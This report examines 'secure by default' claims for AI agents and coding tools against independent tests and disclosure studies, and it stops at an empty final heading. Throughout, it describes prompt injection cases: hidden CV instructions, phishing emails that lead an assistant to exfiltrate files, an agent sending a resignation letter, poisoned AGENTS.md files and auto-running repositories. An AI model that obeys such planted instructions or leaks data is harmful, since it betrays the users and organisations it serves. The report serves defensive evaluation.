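# "Secure by default" claims for AI products and what independent tests show

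## What "secure by default" means and what AI products must withstand

In software security, a product is "secure by default" if it is safe to use as delivered, with its protections switched on and nothing more to configure or buy. Vendors of AI assistants, coding tools and security filters make this claim or similar ones, such as "isolated" and "enterprise-grade", but their claims do not always match what other people measure. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested how well Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, resists hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads. The firm reported that attacks succeeded 0.00% of the time across 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried his own attack, which worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of runs (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*).

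### The official definitions

The official definition of "secure by default" comes from *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber security authorities of six other countries. A product is secure by default if it resists the prevalent ways of breaking in "out of the box", at no extra charge and with no extra work for the user. The agencies compare this to seatbelts, which carmakers include in every new car. The product must also make customers "acutely aware" that moving away from the safe settings makes a compromise more likely unless they add other controls. Because the definition covers only prevalent attacks, a product can satisfy it and still fall to an unusual one.

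The agencies ask for measures such as no shared default passwords, multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity) that stays on unless an administrator turns it off, and security logs at no added cost. They say manufacturers should ideally build in the safest option where possible instead of offering a setting.

Secure by design is the broader idea and concerns how a manufacturer builds the product. Developers identify the likely threats before they start and choose methods that prevent whole classes of weakness, such as writing software in a programming language that prevents memory errors. The agencies accept that such products will still have vulnerabilities. An October 2023 update, which the Australian Signals Directorate also publishes, calls secure by default "a form of secure by design" and extends both ideas to makers of AI systems and models, while acknowledging that some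 practices may need changes for AI. For example, an assistant that arrives with outgoing email switched off is secure by default in that respect, while one with no component that can send email is secure by design against the same risk, because nobody can turn the feature on.

Many manufacturers instead ship products with convenient settings and a hardening guide, which lists what the customer should lock down afterwards. The agencies object that many customers never learn the guide exists, others lack the expertise to apply it, and attackers can use it to find weak features. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's update, some guides don't work even when customers follow them faithfully, because the engineers who wrote them didn't know enough about how attackers operate.

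The agencies' alternative is a "loosening guide". The product arrives locked down, and the guide explains which restrictions a customer might lift and the risk of lifting each, clearly enough for a senior executive to weigh the decision. For an AI agent, one entry might describe how much time the user saves by letting the agent run commands without asking, and which files an attacker could then reach.

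The guidance is not binding, although the EU has since made a secure default configuration a legal requirement. CISA's *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches*, the page that announced the guidance, is now in an archive of material that may not reflect current policy. But the term is still in official use. It has its own heading in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with US, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies. The document covers AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a browser, a shell or email. Its main recommendation under that heading is that agents should, by default, stop and refer uncertain situations to a human reviewer. This is harder to deliver than a strong password rule. A vendor can include the instruction to stop, but it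 helps only if the agent recognizes the situation as uncertain, and in a successful attack the agent typically handles the attacker's request as part of its ordinary task.

### Why the phrase fits ordinary software better

An auditor can check whether a server ships with a default password or a port open to the internet. The answer is yes or no, is the same for every copy of that version, and stays the same until somebody changes it. But a language model's response to hostile text is probabilistic, and an auditor can't determine it by checking the settings.

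SQL injection, an older problem, is a useful comparison. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and for years attackers could type commands into a web form and have the database run them. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the command so that the database never interprets the input as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have nowhere to apply an equivalent fix, because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from it.

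Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. The injection is indirect when, as here, the attacker hides the text in a page, email or file that the system reads. David C thinks it may never be possible to eliminate prompt injection as developers can eliminate SQL injection, and he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it.

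OpenAI came to much the same conclusion, even though it sells a browser agent and has a commercial interest in a more optimistic view. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company admits that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" and that deterministic guarantees, meaning ones that hold every time, are hard to give.

AI agents also differ from ordinary software in two ways that limit what tests can show. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that the same prompt can lead an agent to different actions because of chance in the model, changes in the surrounding text or changes in the environment. Passing a single test therefore shows little. The vendor can also replace the model. After an internal tool found a new class of attacks on the Atlas browser agent, OpenAI trained a new version of the model against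 them and sent it to all users. The update may well have made Atlas safer, but any test results from the week before were for a different model.

Developers can, however, put the protection outside the model, where ordinary engineering applies. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes one such design, called CaMeL. CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program in a restricted language. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces a security policy on every step. Text from a stranger's email can then supply data to the program but cannot rewrite it. Secure by design is therefore a meaningful goal for agents, though this protection makes them less useful. The Forum doubts that deterministic controls alone can strike the right balance between security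 and usefulness, which is why most products combine them with statistical ones.

### The layers of an AI product

Prompt injection is one of several attacks that an AI product has to withstand. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets the model to break its own rules. Attackers can also tamper with a tool an agent relies on, or plant false information in the agent's memory that affects later sessions. The outcome of an attack depends on the model and on the product's other layers, which work in different ways.

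| Layer | What it does | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Processes the text and proposes the next action | By probability |
| Guardrail | Inspects what goes into or comes out of the model and blocks what it scores as harmful | Mostly by probability, where it is a trained classifier |
| Permissions | Set which tools, accounts and data the agent may use | By fixed rule |
| Sandbox | Limits which files, networks and credentials running code can reach | By fixed rule |
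| Customer's configuration | Connects accounts, grants exceptions and decides which actions need approval | By fixed rule, which the customer can change |

The harness is the software that connects these. It assembles the prompts, keeps the memory and passes the model's requests to the tools.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. Suppose a stranger sends an employee an email with hidden instructions, and the employee asks an assistant to summarise the day's unread mail. The assistant opens the message along with the rest, and the guardrail scores the text. If the wording is unlike the attacks in the guardrail's training data, the score may be low enough for the message to go through.

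The model now has the employee's request and the stranger's instructions in the same stream of text. Its developer has probably trained it to prioritize the employee, and that may be enough most of the time. When it isn't, the model tries to retrieve a confidential file and send it out in a message.

From here on, the outcome depends on fixed rules. If the assistant has no permission to open the folder, the attack ends. A sandbox can keep the assistant's code away from other files and unknown servers, but it doesn't prevent misuse of an email account that the customer has deliberately connected. The last obstacle is the approval step before sending. If the customer has turned that off to save time, or the employee clicks through it without reading, the assistant sends the file. Security specialists call this exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system.

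OpenAI has shown a chain of this kind in its own product. Its automated attacker placed a malicious email in a test inbox, and when the user asked the Atlas agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published on 5 December 2026, reports three related methods of stealing data through Microsoft's assistant. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to click on anything.

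The email attack works only if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests measures such as processing mail only from trusted senders or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. An injection that does little harm in a tightly restricted agent can cause a serious leak in one with broad access to files and stored passwords. So two customers of one product, with the same model and guardrail, can face very different risks.

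### Four things a claim may be about

A vendor that calls a product secure may be making a claim about a setting, a boundary, a rate or a process, and each type of claim needs different evidence.

A setting is a choice that the product arrives with, such as asking the user before running a command. Buyers can verify it by opening a new account, provided they note the version and the plan, because vendors change defaults. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that Anthropic would switch new sessions on most plans to auto mode from 14 August. Auto mode replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic check. Inspection shows that a setting is on, but not whether it is enough. In August 2026 the security company Novee disclosed critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found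 in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, Novee found them in the vendors' own code repositories, running the default configurations.

A boundary is a limit that should hold every time, such as one that keeps code off the network or stops an agent from opening a particular folder. An auditor can inspect the rules that define it and then try to cross it. One crossing refutes the claim that it holds, as when testers found a gap in an Amazon Web Services sandbox. Failed attempts add confidence but don't prove that no route exists. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports that the response to Rehberger's attack was to recommend relying on operating system isolation and control of outgoing network traffic. Crosley agrees, and thinks most developers had been trusting the wrong layer.

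A rate is the share of attacks that succeed, or that a filter catches, and measuring it requires trials. The commissioned test reported a rate of 0.00%, with no successes in 720 runs. If the runs are independent, the true rate is below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If the ten runs of each scenario tend to have the same result, they count as closer to 72 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 4%. Rehberger's main attack succeeded in three of five runs, which at the same confidence level is consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 15% to 95%.

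Both results can be right because each holds only for the attacks its tester tried. Rehberger's attack contained no order to do anything harmful, so a test set of hidden orders would not include it. Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying, before the evaluation came out, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". That sounds like a claim about a boundary, though the evidence behind it was a rate.

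A vendor's security process can include searching for new attacks, training the model against them, hiring outside testers and holding a certificate. An auditor can check the records to confirm that this work was done. The 2023 guidance accepts that no single document proves a security programme is sound, and it asks manufacturers to measure and publish how their products perform in customers' use. For an AI product, that means repeating the tests on each new version, because a record of diligent testing does not show how often the current model follows instructions from an untrusted source.

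## How vendors describe the security of AI products

Vendors often mix claims about settings, boundaries, rates and processes in one sentence. In April 2026 Google relaunched Gemini Enterprise, its platform for building and running AI agents. Two Google vice presidents told customers in *The new Gemini Enterprise* (Delahunty and Gerstenhaber, 2026) that security and identity "are included by default", so customers could "stop worrying about managing risk". An administrator can check part of the first claim by creating an agent and looking for its identity record. No test could refute the second claim, because it doesn't specify a result the product has to achieve.

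### Ten claims and what would refute them

The table below sorts ten claims by kind. Google's claims come from the relaunch post and from *Enabling the agentic enterprise* (Thomas, 2026), which announced agents from partner companies for the same platform a day later. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) covers Copilot Actions, which lets an agent work on a user's PC, and its *Ambient and autonomous security for the agentic era* (2025) covers Agent 365, which companies use to manage their agents. OpenAI's claim is in *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex. Anthropic's are in the documentation for Claude Code and a help page for Cowork, its agent for office work.

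| Kind | Vendor and product | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Microsoft, Copilot Actions, October 2025 | "disabled by default" | The feature runs on a PC where nobody has switched it on |
| Setting | Anthropic, Claude Code, June 2026 | "strict read-only permissions by default" | A new session edits a file without asking |
| Setting | OpenAI, Codex, June 2026 | "network access turned off" by default | A command in a new session reaches an outside server without approval |
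| Boundary | Microsoft, Copilot Actions, October 2025 | Agents work in "a contained environment" | An agent reaches files that nobody opened to it |
| Boundary | Anthropic, Cowork, undated | Cloud work runs in an "isolated, temporary" environment | Code in one session reads another customer's data, or files outlive the session |
| Boundary | Thomas, Gemini Enterprise, April 2026 | Screening will "guarantee your data is never used for model training" | A customer's records turn up in training data |
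| Rate | Delahunty and Gerstenhaber, Gemini Enterprise, April 2026 | The Model Armor filter "protects against activities like prompt injection" | Nothing, until Google states a rate |
| Rate | Microsoft, Agent 365, November 2025 | "comprehensive protection from external and internal threats" | One successful attack, if "comprehensive" means complete |
| Process | Anthropic, Claude Code, June 2026 | Developed under a "comprehensive security program" | The audit reports have lapsed or leave Claude Code out |
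| Process | Thomas, Gemini Enterprise, April 2026 | Partner agents pass "a strict four-step evaluation" | Google lists an agent that never went through it |

None of the ten uses the exact words "secure by default". Delahunty and Gerstenhaber come closest, and they also call the platform's architecture "secure-by-design". They use that term for central control, in which each agent has a cryptographic ID, a gateway manages the traffic between agents and data, and Model Armor inspects that traffic. As CISA and its partners use the term, a product that is secure by design against prompt injection would not have the weakness at all. The platform's controls are useful, because an ID helps an administrator trace a hijacked agent afterwards and a guardrail catches some attacks, but they don't remove the weakness.

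Claims about settings are the easiest to test. Microsoft names the Windows setting that turns on Copilot Actions, so a buyer can check it on a new PC. These claims can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) described Claude Code as read-only by default, and the company's documentation still did in June 2026, but the switch to auto mode that Willison reported was due that August.

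Thomas's guarantee about training data is much harder to test. A traffic filter can stop some data from reaching a partner's agent, but whether anyone trains a model on the data that gets through depends on the recipient, and the customer has almost no way to find out.

The four-step evaluation covers basic functionality, output accuracy, autonomous execution and "enterprise standards". It doesn't list resistance to hostile instructions, though the last heading may include it. A buyer who sees Google's label on a partner's agent should therefore ask whether anyone has tested the agent with attacks, and what the results were.

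Microsoft would presumably say that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive protection" refers to the range of functions. The same post lists these functions, including finding misconfigurations and auditing what agents do, and a buyer can test each one. A headline such as Google Cloud's *Create, deploy, and govern AI agents on our single, secure platform* contains no claim that a buyer can test.

### One product, several descriptions

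The wording also changes with the type of page, as with Cowork. Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely* lists "multiple layers of protection", including training the model to refuse malicious instructions. On the same page, Anthropic "strongly" advises against using Cowork's built-in browser, or its Chrome extension, for anything that involves sensitive information. For many offices, this rules out much of the work they would want to hand over.

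According to Anthropic's technical page for administrators, only part of the agent is "isolated" on a desktop computer. Shell commands and the code that Claude writes run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own network filter. The rest of the agent runs directly on the user's device, including handling the conversation, reading and writing files in connected folders, and fetching web pages. A permission system in the application controls access to these.

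The difference matters if a hidden instruction causes the model to open a file in a connected folder and put its contents into a web request. Neither step takes place inside the virtual machine, so the attacker does not have to break out of it. The application's permission rules and the organization's network settings have to stop the attack. Anthropic's two descriptions are compatible, since the help page describes "isolated cloud execution" and the technical page describes the desktop, but a buyer who has read only the help page could easily expect the same isolation on the desktop.

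In *Claude Cowork*, a security review for its staff and students, Syracuse University gave weight to Anthropic's "research preview" label. The university took the label to mean that the safety mechanisms were still being hardened. It also objected that administrators could not manage plugins centrally, and it pointed users to Claude's ordinary chat product instead of Cowork.

OpenAI's documentation for Codex also opens with a general assurance, that Codex "helps protect your code and data", and gives the conditions further down. One network check reduces a particular risk but "does not eliminate it", and if a user turns off the sandbox inside a container, a malicious project may steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. OpenAI (2026) describes a stricter setup than the default for its own staff, with rules they cannot override, a list of permitted network destinations,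 and detailed logging, which is off by default.

### What the same companies tell specialists

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which published a brief on agent security for developers and security staff in June 2026. The brief is much more cautious than the product pages. The Forum describes research on prompt injection as "still maturing" and concludes that a secure agent should not rely on detection alone. Google, by contrast, says that Model Armor, a detection product, "protects against" prompt injection.

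The brief also divides responsibility for security. Developers defend the model against injection and poisoned memory. Organizations that deploy an agent handle sandboxing, access rights, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs. Companies that supply tools and harnesses share responsibility, as do the websites an agent visits. Users decide what to connect and which permissions to grant. This division leaves a large share of the security work to customers, so they can hardly "stop worrying about managing risk".

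The Forum then lists problems that remain open, and several of them bear directly on the claims in the table:

- Many agent security issues have no standard benchmark or method of adversarial testing. Two vendors can both call their agents robust without having measured the same thing.
- Existing login standards assume software that behaves predictably and acts for one known party. A cryptographic ID such as Google's shows which agent acted, but it can't show whether the instruction came from the employee or from a stranger's email.
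- Granting a permission for one task and revoking it afterwards would limit the damage from an attack, but it gets in the way of recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day.
- Monitoring designed around human actions may miss what happens in long workflows with several agents, and closer monitoring can intrude on users' privacy.
- Some users click through approval requests without reading them, and the Forum worries that this creates only an "illusion of oversight".

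The companies are about as frank when they write for specialists under their own names. OpenAI tells enterprise security teams in a paper that controls must still work when agents are "mistaken or misaligned", and that content an agent retrieves can influence its behavior. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* warns that a well-trained model "can still be exploited" through a badly configured harness or a tool with too many permissions. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, makes the point in the title of *Zero risk isn't the job*. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* explains that agents plan and act on their own at machine speed, which raises new questions for information security.

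Most of the marketing does not strictly contradict this. A product can help protect data while prompt injection remains unsolved, and Anthropic's description of Claude Code as "built with security at its core" is compatible with almost any rate of successful attacks. Buyers therefore learn little from such phrases, which vendors can use with little risk of being proved wrong. Google's advice to stop worrying is the exception, because customers who follow it would give up a task that the Forum assigns to them.

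### How much outsiders can check

Two studies have counted what vendors disclose. One, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), recorded 45 items of information about each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers used public documents and correspondence with developers, and ran no attacks. Eight of the items concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information for 135 of them.

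| What Staufer and colleagues looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| No compliance standard documented | 5 |

Claude, ChatGPT and Codex are the three agents with documented outside tests. Few agents have their own system cards, and a card that covers only the underlying model leaves out the harness, the tools and the permissions. Vendors are much more willing to document their processes than to publish a rate. As the last row shows, all but five of the agents come with some compliance standard, such as a security certificate, but only five come with internal safety results.

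The gaps in disclosure are widest in products for businesses. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66% of the safety entries on enterprise agents, compared with 44% for chat agents. Companies whose platforms let customers build their own agents, including Salesforce and Zapier, generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protection. HubSpot, which sells a similar product, names the firm that did its penetration test but has not published the method or results.

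Google Cloud describes the governance of Gemini Enterprise as "enterprise-grade" and "built-in from day one". The AI Agent Index lists its user approval requirements as "None", which means the researchers confirmed that there were none. They write "None found" when they lack information. The index's cutoff date was before the April relaunch, so Google may have changed this since.

A vendor with an empty entry may have run tests without publishing the results. Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct their entries. About a quarter replied, but only four sent substantive comments.

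The second study covers more agents and makes a stronger claim. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, scored 100 agents and reported that only 17% of the defences they credited had public evidence behind them. They rate each agent on three scales:

- Attack surface (A), from 1 to 10, is how easily someone can compromise the agent.
- Blast radius (B), from 1 to 10, is how much damage a compromised agent can do.
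- Defence controls (D), from 0 to 15, is the sum of five scores of up to 3 points each, for input filtering, isolation, limits on actions, output filtering and monitoring.

Under the scoring rules in Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, only the documented default configuration counts, so a sandbox that the customer has to switch on earns no points. The quality of the evidence also limits each defence score. A score of three requires evidence that outsiders can verify, such as published research or open code, with certificates as support. Technical documentation from the vendor earns at most two points, and a defence that the rater only infers from the product's architecture earns one.

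The 17% therefore measures how much outsiders can verify, and a defence in the other 83% may still work well. Neelou and colleagues overstate the problem when they sometimes write that the 83% rest on "no public evidence", because a vendor's published documentation is public and can earn points under their rules. These defences lack confirmation from anyone except the vendor. Adversa AI concedes that its rules penalize strong defences in closed products. It also describes the penalty inconsistently, allowing such products two points in the table but only one in a later passage.

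In another respect, the 17% may be too high, because Neelou and colleagues count documented compliance as public evidence. They found almost no correlation between a vendor's certificates and its agent's defences once they excluded monitoring. They also observe that even well-resourced vendors ship guardrails that flag an attack without blocking it, so a buyer should check whether a vendor claims its product "detects" attacks or "blocks" them.

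The three scales combine into one number by the formula

Score = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A higher score is better, because it is meant to show how much capability an organization can safely take on. When the defence rating D is 7, which Adversa AI regards as adequate, the score equals the blast radius B. An agent with A = 6 and B = 8 then scores 8, while the same agent with no defences scores about 3.6. But an agent with adequate defences and a blast radius of 2.5 scores only 2.5, which Adversa AI labels "Critical Risk" even though it labels the same blast radius "Low Risk", so the separate scales are a better guide than the total.

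For this study, a series of AI systems collected public documents on the 100 agents, wrote the profiles and calculated the scores, and people reviewed flagged results and approved the final set. Nobody attacked the agents, although SecurityWeek's coverage referred to "tested agents". For example, Adversa AI's profile *Claude Cowork Agent Security Risks* gives the product 3 out of 4 for exposure through its outputs, on the grounds that it can submit web forms and write to connected services with nothing to block a leak. That score is based on documents and other people's research, and an actual test might find a control that the documents don't mention.

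Adversa AI also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells security testing for AI systems and gains when buyers distrust vendors' claims. Its own account of the study, *The AI risk quadrant for agents*, appears on a site that invites visitors to book a demo. All three named authors work at the company. Adversa AI describes the report as independent and vendor-neutral, and says that contributors and reviewers came from organizations such as NIST, Cisco and CrowdStrike. However, it publishes its weights and rules, so a critic can recalculate any score, and Staufer and colleagues, academics who used a different method, found much the same lack of evidence.

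### Why vendors disclose so little

Vendors have some good reasons to withhold security details. Describing in detail which attacks succeeded, or how a guardrail scores text, would help attackers. CISA and its partners made the same complaint about hardening guides. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a trade-off between agent security and "meaningful transparency". A product page of a few hundred words also cannot list every condition under which a sandbox is secure. Anthropic and OpenAI publish many of those conditions where an administrator would look for them.

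Openness can also make a product look worse than its competitors. Neelou and colleagues point out that the agents researchers have studied most have the longest lists of known flaws, so a casual reader may conclude that they are the least secure. Adversa AI's own formula adds to this problem because it raises an agent's attack surface score for published flaws, which an agent that nobody has examined won't have.

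These reasons justify keeping attack texts and filter rules private. They are a much weaker justification for withholding the number of attempts, the number that succeeded, who ran the test and which version they tested, because those details tell an attacker little. Lack of space doesn't explain a sentence like Google's about managing risk either, since a link to the conditions would have fit in the same space. Claude Code was the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight safety items. Outsiders can also compare Rehberger's result with the commissioned test of that agent, because both are public. For most other agents in the Index, the vendor has published no figure that outsiders could dispute.

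## Default settings of AI agents and coding tools

Seven default settings largely determine how much damage an AI agent or coding tool can do after it follows a hostile instruction. The safe value of each setting has a drawback for the user.

| Setting | Safe value | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Off, or limited to approved sites | The agent has to ask before it installs a package or contacts a server |
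| File access | Writing only inside the current project | Jobs that span several projects need extra approvals |
| Approval before actions | The agent asks before it changes or sends anything important | Interruptions, and long jobs that stall while nobody is at the desk |
| Trust in opened folders | None until the user grants it | The project's own settings and tools don't load, and some products also switch off their AI features |
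| Connected accounts | None, or read-only | The user sends emails and updates records by hand |
| Memory | Off, or closed to untrusted text | The user repeats preferences and project details in each session |
| Logging | On, with the records out of the agent's reach | Storage costs, and records that may contain source code or private prompts |

Logging doesn't stop an attack, and whether the safe default is on or off is debatable. OpenAI turns off the export of Codex's activity records by default to keep local runs "self-contained". When a customer turns it on, the records omit the text of the user's prompts unless the customer chooses to include it. A freelance developer may well prefer these defaults, but a company that has to reconstruct an incident probably won't.

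### Codex as shipped and as configured

OpenAI's claim that Codex has network access off by default is specific enough to test. It is supported by a sandbox, which the user's operating system enforces and which determines what Codex's commands can do, and an approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask.

Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a bug and run the tests. Codex can edit the project and run the tests without asking. If the fix needs a library from the internet, the sandbox blocks the download and Codex requests permission. The sandbox would also block the upload if a hidden instruction told Codex to upload a file. This protection works even if the attacker has fooled the model, but the approval step helps only if the developer reads the request and refuses it.

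Several smaller defaults support the two layers. Inside the project, Codex cannot write to the folders that hold its configuration or the project's version history. In a folder without version control, it recommends read-only mode. Its web search uses an index maintained by OpenAI rather than live pages, though OpenAI tells users to treat the results as untrusted. In the cloud version, a setup phase has network access and can use stored secrets, but OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent starts. The agent then works offline unless the customer enables internet access.

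Users can loosen the layers separately, with quite different effects.

| What the user changes | What remains | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off approval requests but keeps the sandbox | Commands have no network and can write only inside the project | The chance to allow a blocked action when a task needs it |
| Turns on network access | The limit on writing | Control over where commands send data, unless the user also turns on a network filter |
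| Lets an AI reviewer answer approval requests | The same sandbox | A personal decision on each request |
| Chooses full access without approvals | Neither layer | Both layers, and web search switches to live pages |

Turning off approval requests doesn't let Codex's commands access anything new if the sandbox stays on. Turning on network access is riskier than it looks, because the filter that restricts traffic to chosen sites is a separate feature and is off by default. A developer who turns on the network to download one package may therefore give Codex access to every server on the internet.

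OpenAI does fairly well at making customers "acutely aware" of the risk of changing the safe settings, as the official definition requires. Its documentation marks network access and full access as "Elevated Risk", and the command that removes both layers has "dangerously" in its name.

Codex's code is public, so outsiders can check more than the documentation. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) describes strong isolation that uses the operating system's own mechanisms on macOS and Linux. The analysis confirmed that Codex could write only to directories the user had approved and had no outgoing network access by default. OpenAI's documentation has since named a different mechanism for Linux, so the November 2025 analysis is better evidence for the design than for the current version. Buyers can repeat the check using a Codex command that runs any other command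 inside the sandbox.

An auditor should check separately which files Codex can read, because OpenAI states the limit on writing precisely but says only that what Codex can "touch" is "typically" the current workspace. The auditor should also test whether the Linux sandbox runs inside a container such as Docker, because it may fail if the container blocks functions it needs. In that case, OpenAI advises making the container itself the boundary and running Codex with full access inside it, which leaves the customer to build the isolation that the default would have supplied.

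### The trust setting that Cursor leaves off

Cursor, a popular AI code editor, is built on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. Visual Studio Code's Workspace Trust feature is on by default and stops a project from running code automatically until the user marks the folder as trusted. Cursor has the same feature but ships with it off.

In September 2025, Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* showed that, under Cursor's default settings, an attacker could prepare a project that ran code as soon as a developer opened its folder, with no permission prompt. The attacker didn't need to fool a language model. The code ran with the developer's own access, which often includes keys to company cloud systems.

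Cursor does not dispute that Workspace Trust is disabled by default. According to Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025), the company told Oasis that Workspace Trust disables AI and other features, and promised guidance on turning it on but did not mention changing the default. In September 2026, Cursor's *Agent Security* page still listed the feature as "disabled by default" and recommended opening untrusted projects in a basic text editor. Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch* traces the complaint Oasis made back to November 2023, when a Cursor maintainer replied that users could enable the setting themselves.

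Cursor's reason is weaker than it first appears, because users lose AI features only in folders they decline to trust. When Workspace Trust is on, the editor asks them to choose between normal and restricted mode for each new workspace, so keeping AI features in a trusted folder takes one click.

Other vendors have accepted that drawback and restrict their tools until the user trusts a project. Zed, a competing editor, announced a move "toward secure-by-default" in December 2025 and now opens every new project in a restricted mode that ignores the project's own settings and does not start the tools they list. Tools that the user has installed for all projects still run. Snowflake's *Security* page for its CoCo Desktop agent describes a stricter rule, under which the agent stays off until the user trusts the folder. IBM's *Workspace trust* documentation describes a rule between these two for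 its coding agent Bob, which asks once per folder whether the user trusts it. In an untrusted folder, Bob requests approval before every tool call, even if the user has turned on automatic approval elsewhere.

Users who accept a trust prompt may not know how much they are granting. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines project code that can run after a user trusts a folder but before they type anything to the agent. In one scenario, the folder is a take-home exercise for a job interview, which gives the candidate a strong reason to accept. Still, the prompt lets the user decide. Cursor's default would fail the standard used by NCC Group, a security company that reviewed Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. According to IT Brief Australia, NCC Group treats any code that runs before the user accepts a workspace as a vulnerability.

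Cursor's pages also seem to conflict on approvals. *Agent Security* says terminal commands need the user's approval by default. But Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a record of changes to the documentation, lists a mode called Auto-review as the default in June 2026. Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* guide says that in this mode the editor runs pre-approved commands, sandboxes others when it can, and uses a "best-effort" classifier to decide on the rest. A buyer who had read only *Agent Security* would expect a request for each command. Buyers can check the default by installing the current version and having the agent run a harmless command.

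### What Novee found in the vendors' own workflows

Defaults matter even more when nobody is present to approve an agent's actions. Many software projects run an agent automatically on GitHub, a code-sharing site, whenever a stranger opens an "issue" to report a problem. The agent reads the stranger's text while it has access to the project's credentials.

The coding-agent flaws that Novee disclosed were in workflows of this kind. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, points out that the vendors had set up the workflows themselves, so they could not blame a customer's mistake. Elad Meged, the Novee researcher who found the flaws, saw a common pattern in which one part of the software marked something as safe and a later part with more power relied on that label.

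The clearest failure of a default is in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. When no user was present, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it, so an attacker who controlled the folder's contents could run code on the machine. Google's advisory, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (OSV, 2026), rates the flaw 10.0 for severity, the maximum. Since the April 2026 update, the operator has to trust the folder explicitly.

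The same advisory covers a second flaw, in how Gemini CLI handled lists of permitted commands. Google recommends a strict list for workflows that process issues submitted by strangers. But in the mode that skips approvals, Gemini CLI ignored the list's details, so a customer who had permitted one harmless command had in effect permitted every command. This case fits the Australian Signals Directorate's complaint about hardening guides that fail even when customers follow them.

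After the fix, automated jobs that depended on the old behavior stopped loading their settings until somebody updated them, and Google warned that some might fail without an error message. Tightening a loose default after release disrupts existing customers in this way, which is a good reason to start with a strict one.

Meged found three flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code workflow, each after the company had fixed the one before. They led to the theft of credentials, despite 23 checks meant to catch dangerous commands. The last flaw leaked data through requests that Claude Code could make to an outside website without asking. According to Anthropic's advisory, which Corgea reproduces, an attacker needed a way to give the agent untrusted text. Users with automatic updates had already received the fix.

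OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in the same workspace, with more privileges the second time. An attacker could use the first run to plant text in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that the second run trusted. This works much like planting false information in an agent's memory. OpenAI's documentation does not list the file among the paths that Codex protects from changes by default. OpenAI split its workflow into isolated jobs and now describes the file as untrusted input in its documentation. According to Underhill, the researchers warn that other organizations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable.

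Meged's results concern a different setup, so they do not refute OpenAI's claim about network access on a developer's own computer. They show that a default can be sound on a laptop but unsafe in an automated job, so a buyer needs to check it in both.

Other researchers have found serious problems in Anthropic's workflow. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported in January 2026 that an attacker could bypass its permission controls, and that the workflow could read and change a project's code by default. Anthropic fixed the core problem within four days, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. In June, Microsoft (2026) described another way the workflow could expose secrets. Three separate teams have reported flaws in this component, so the main problem is probably its default combination of untrusted text, broad permissions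 and stored credentials rather than any single bug.

All three vendors have patched what Meged reported. His advice to security teams was "Read the defaults, not the documentation."

### Protections that cost extra

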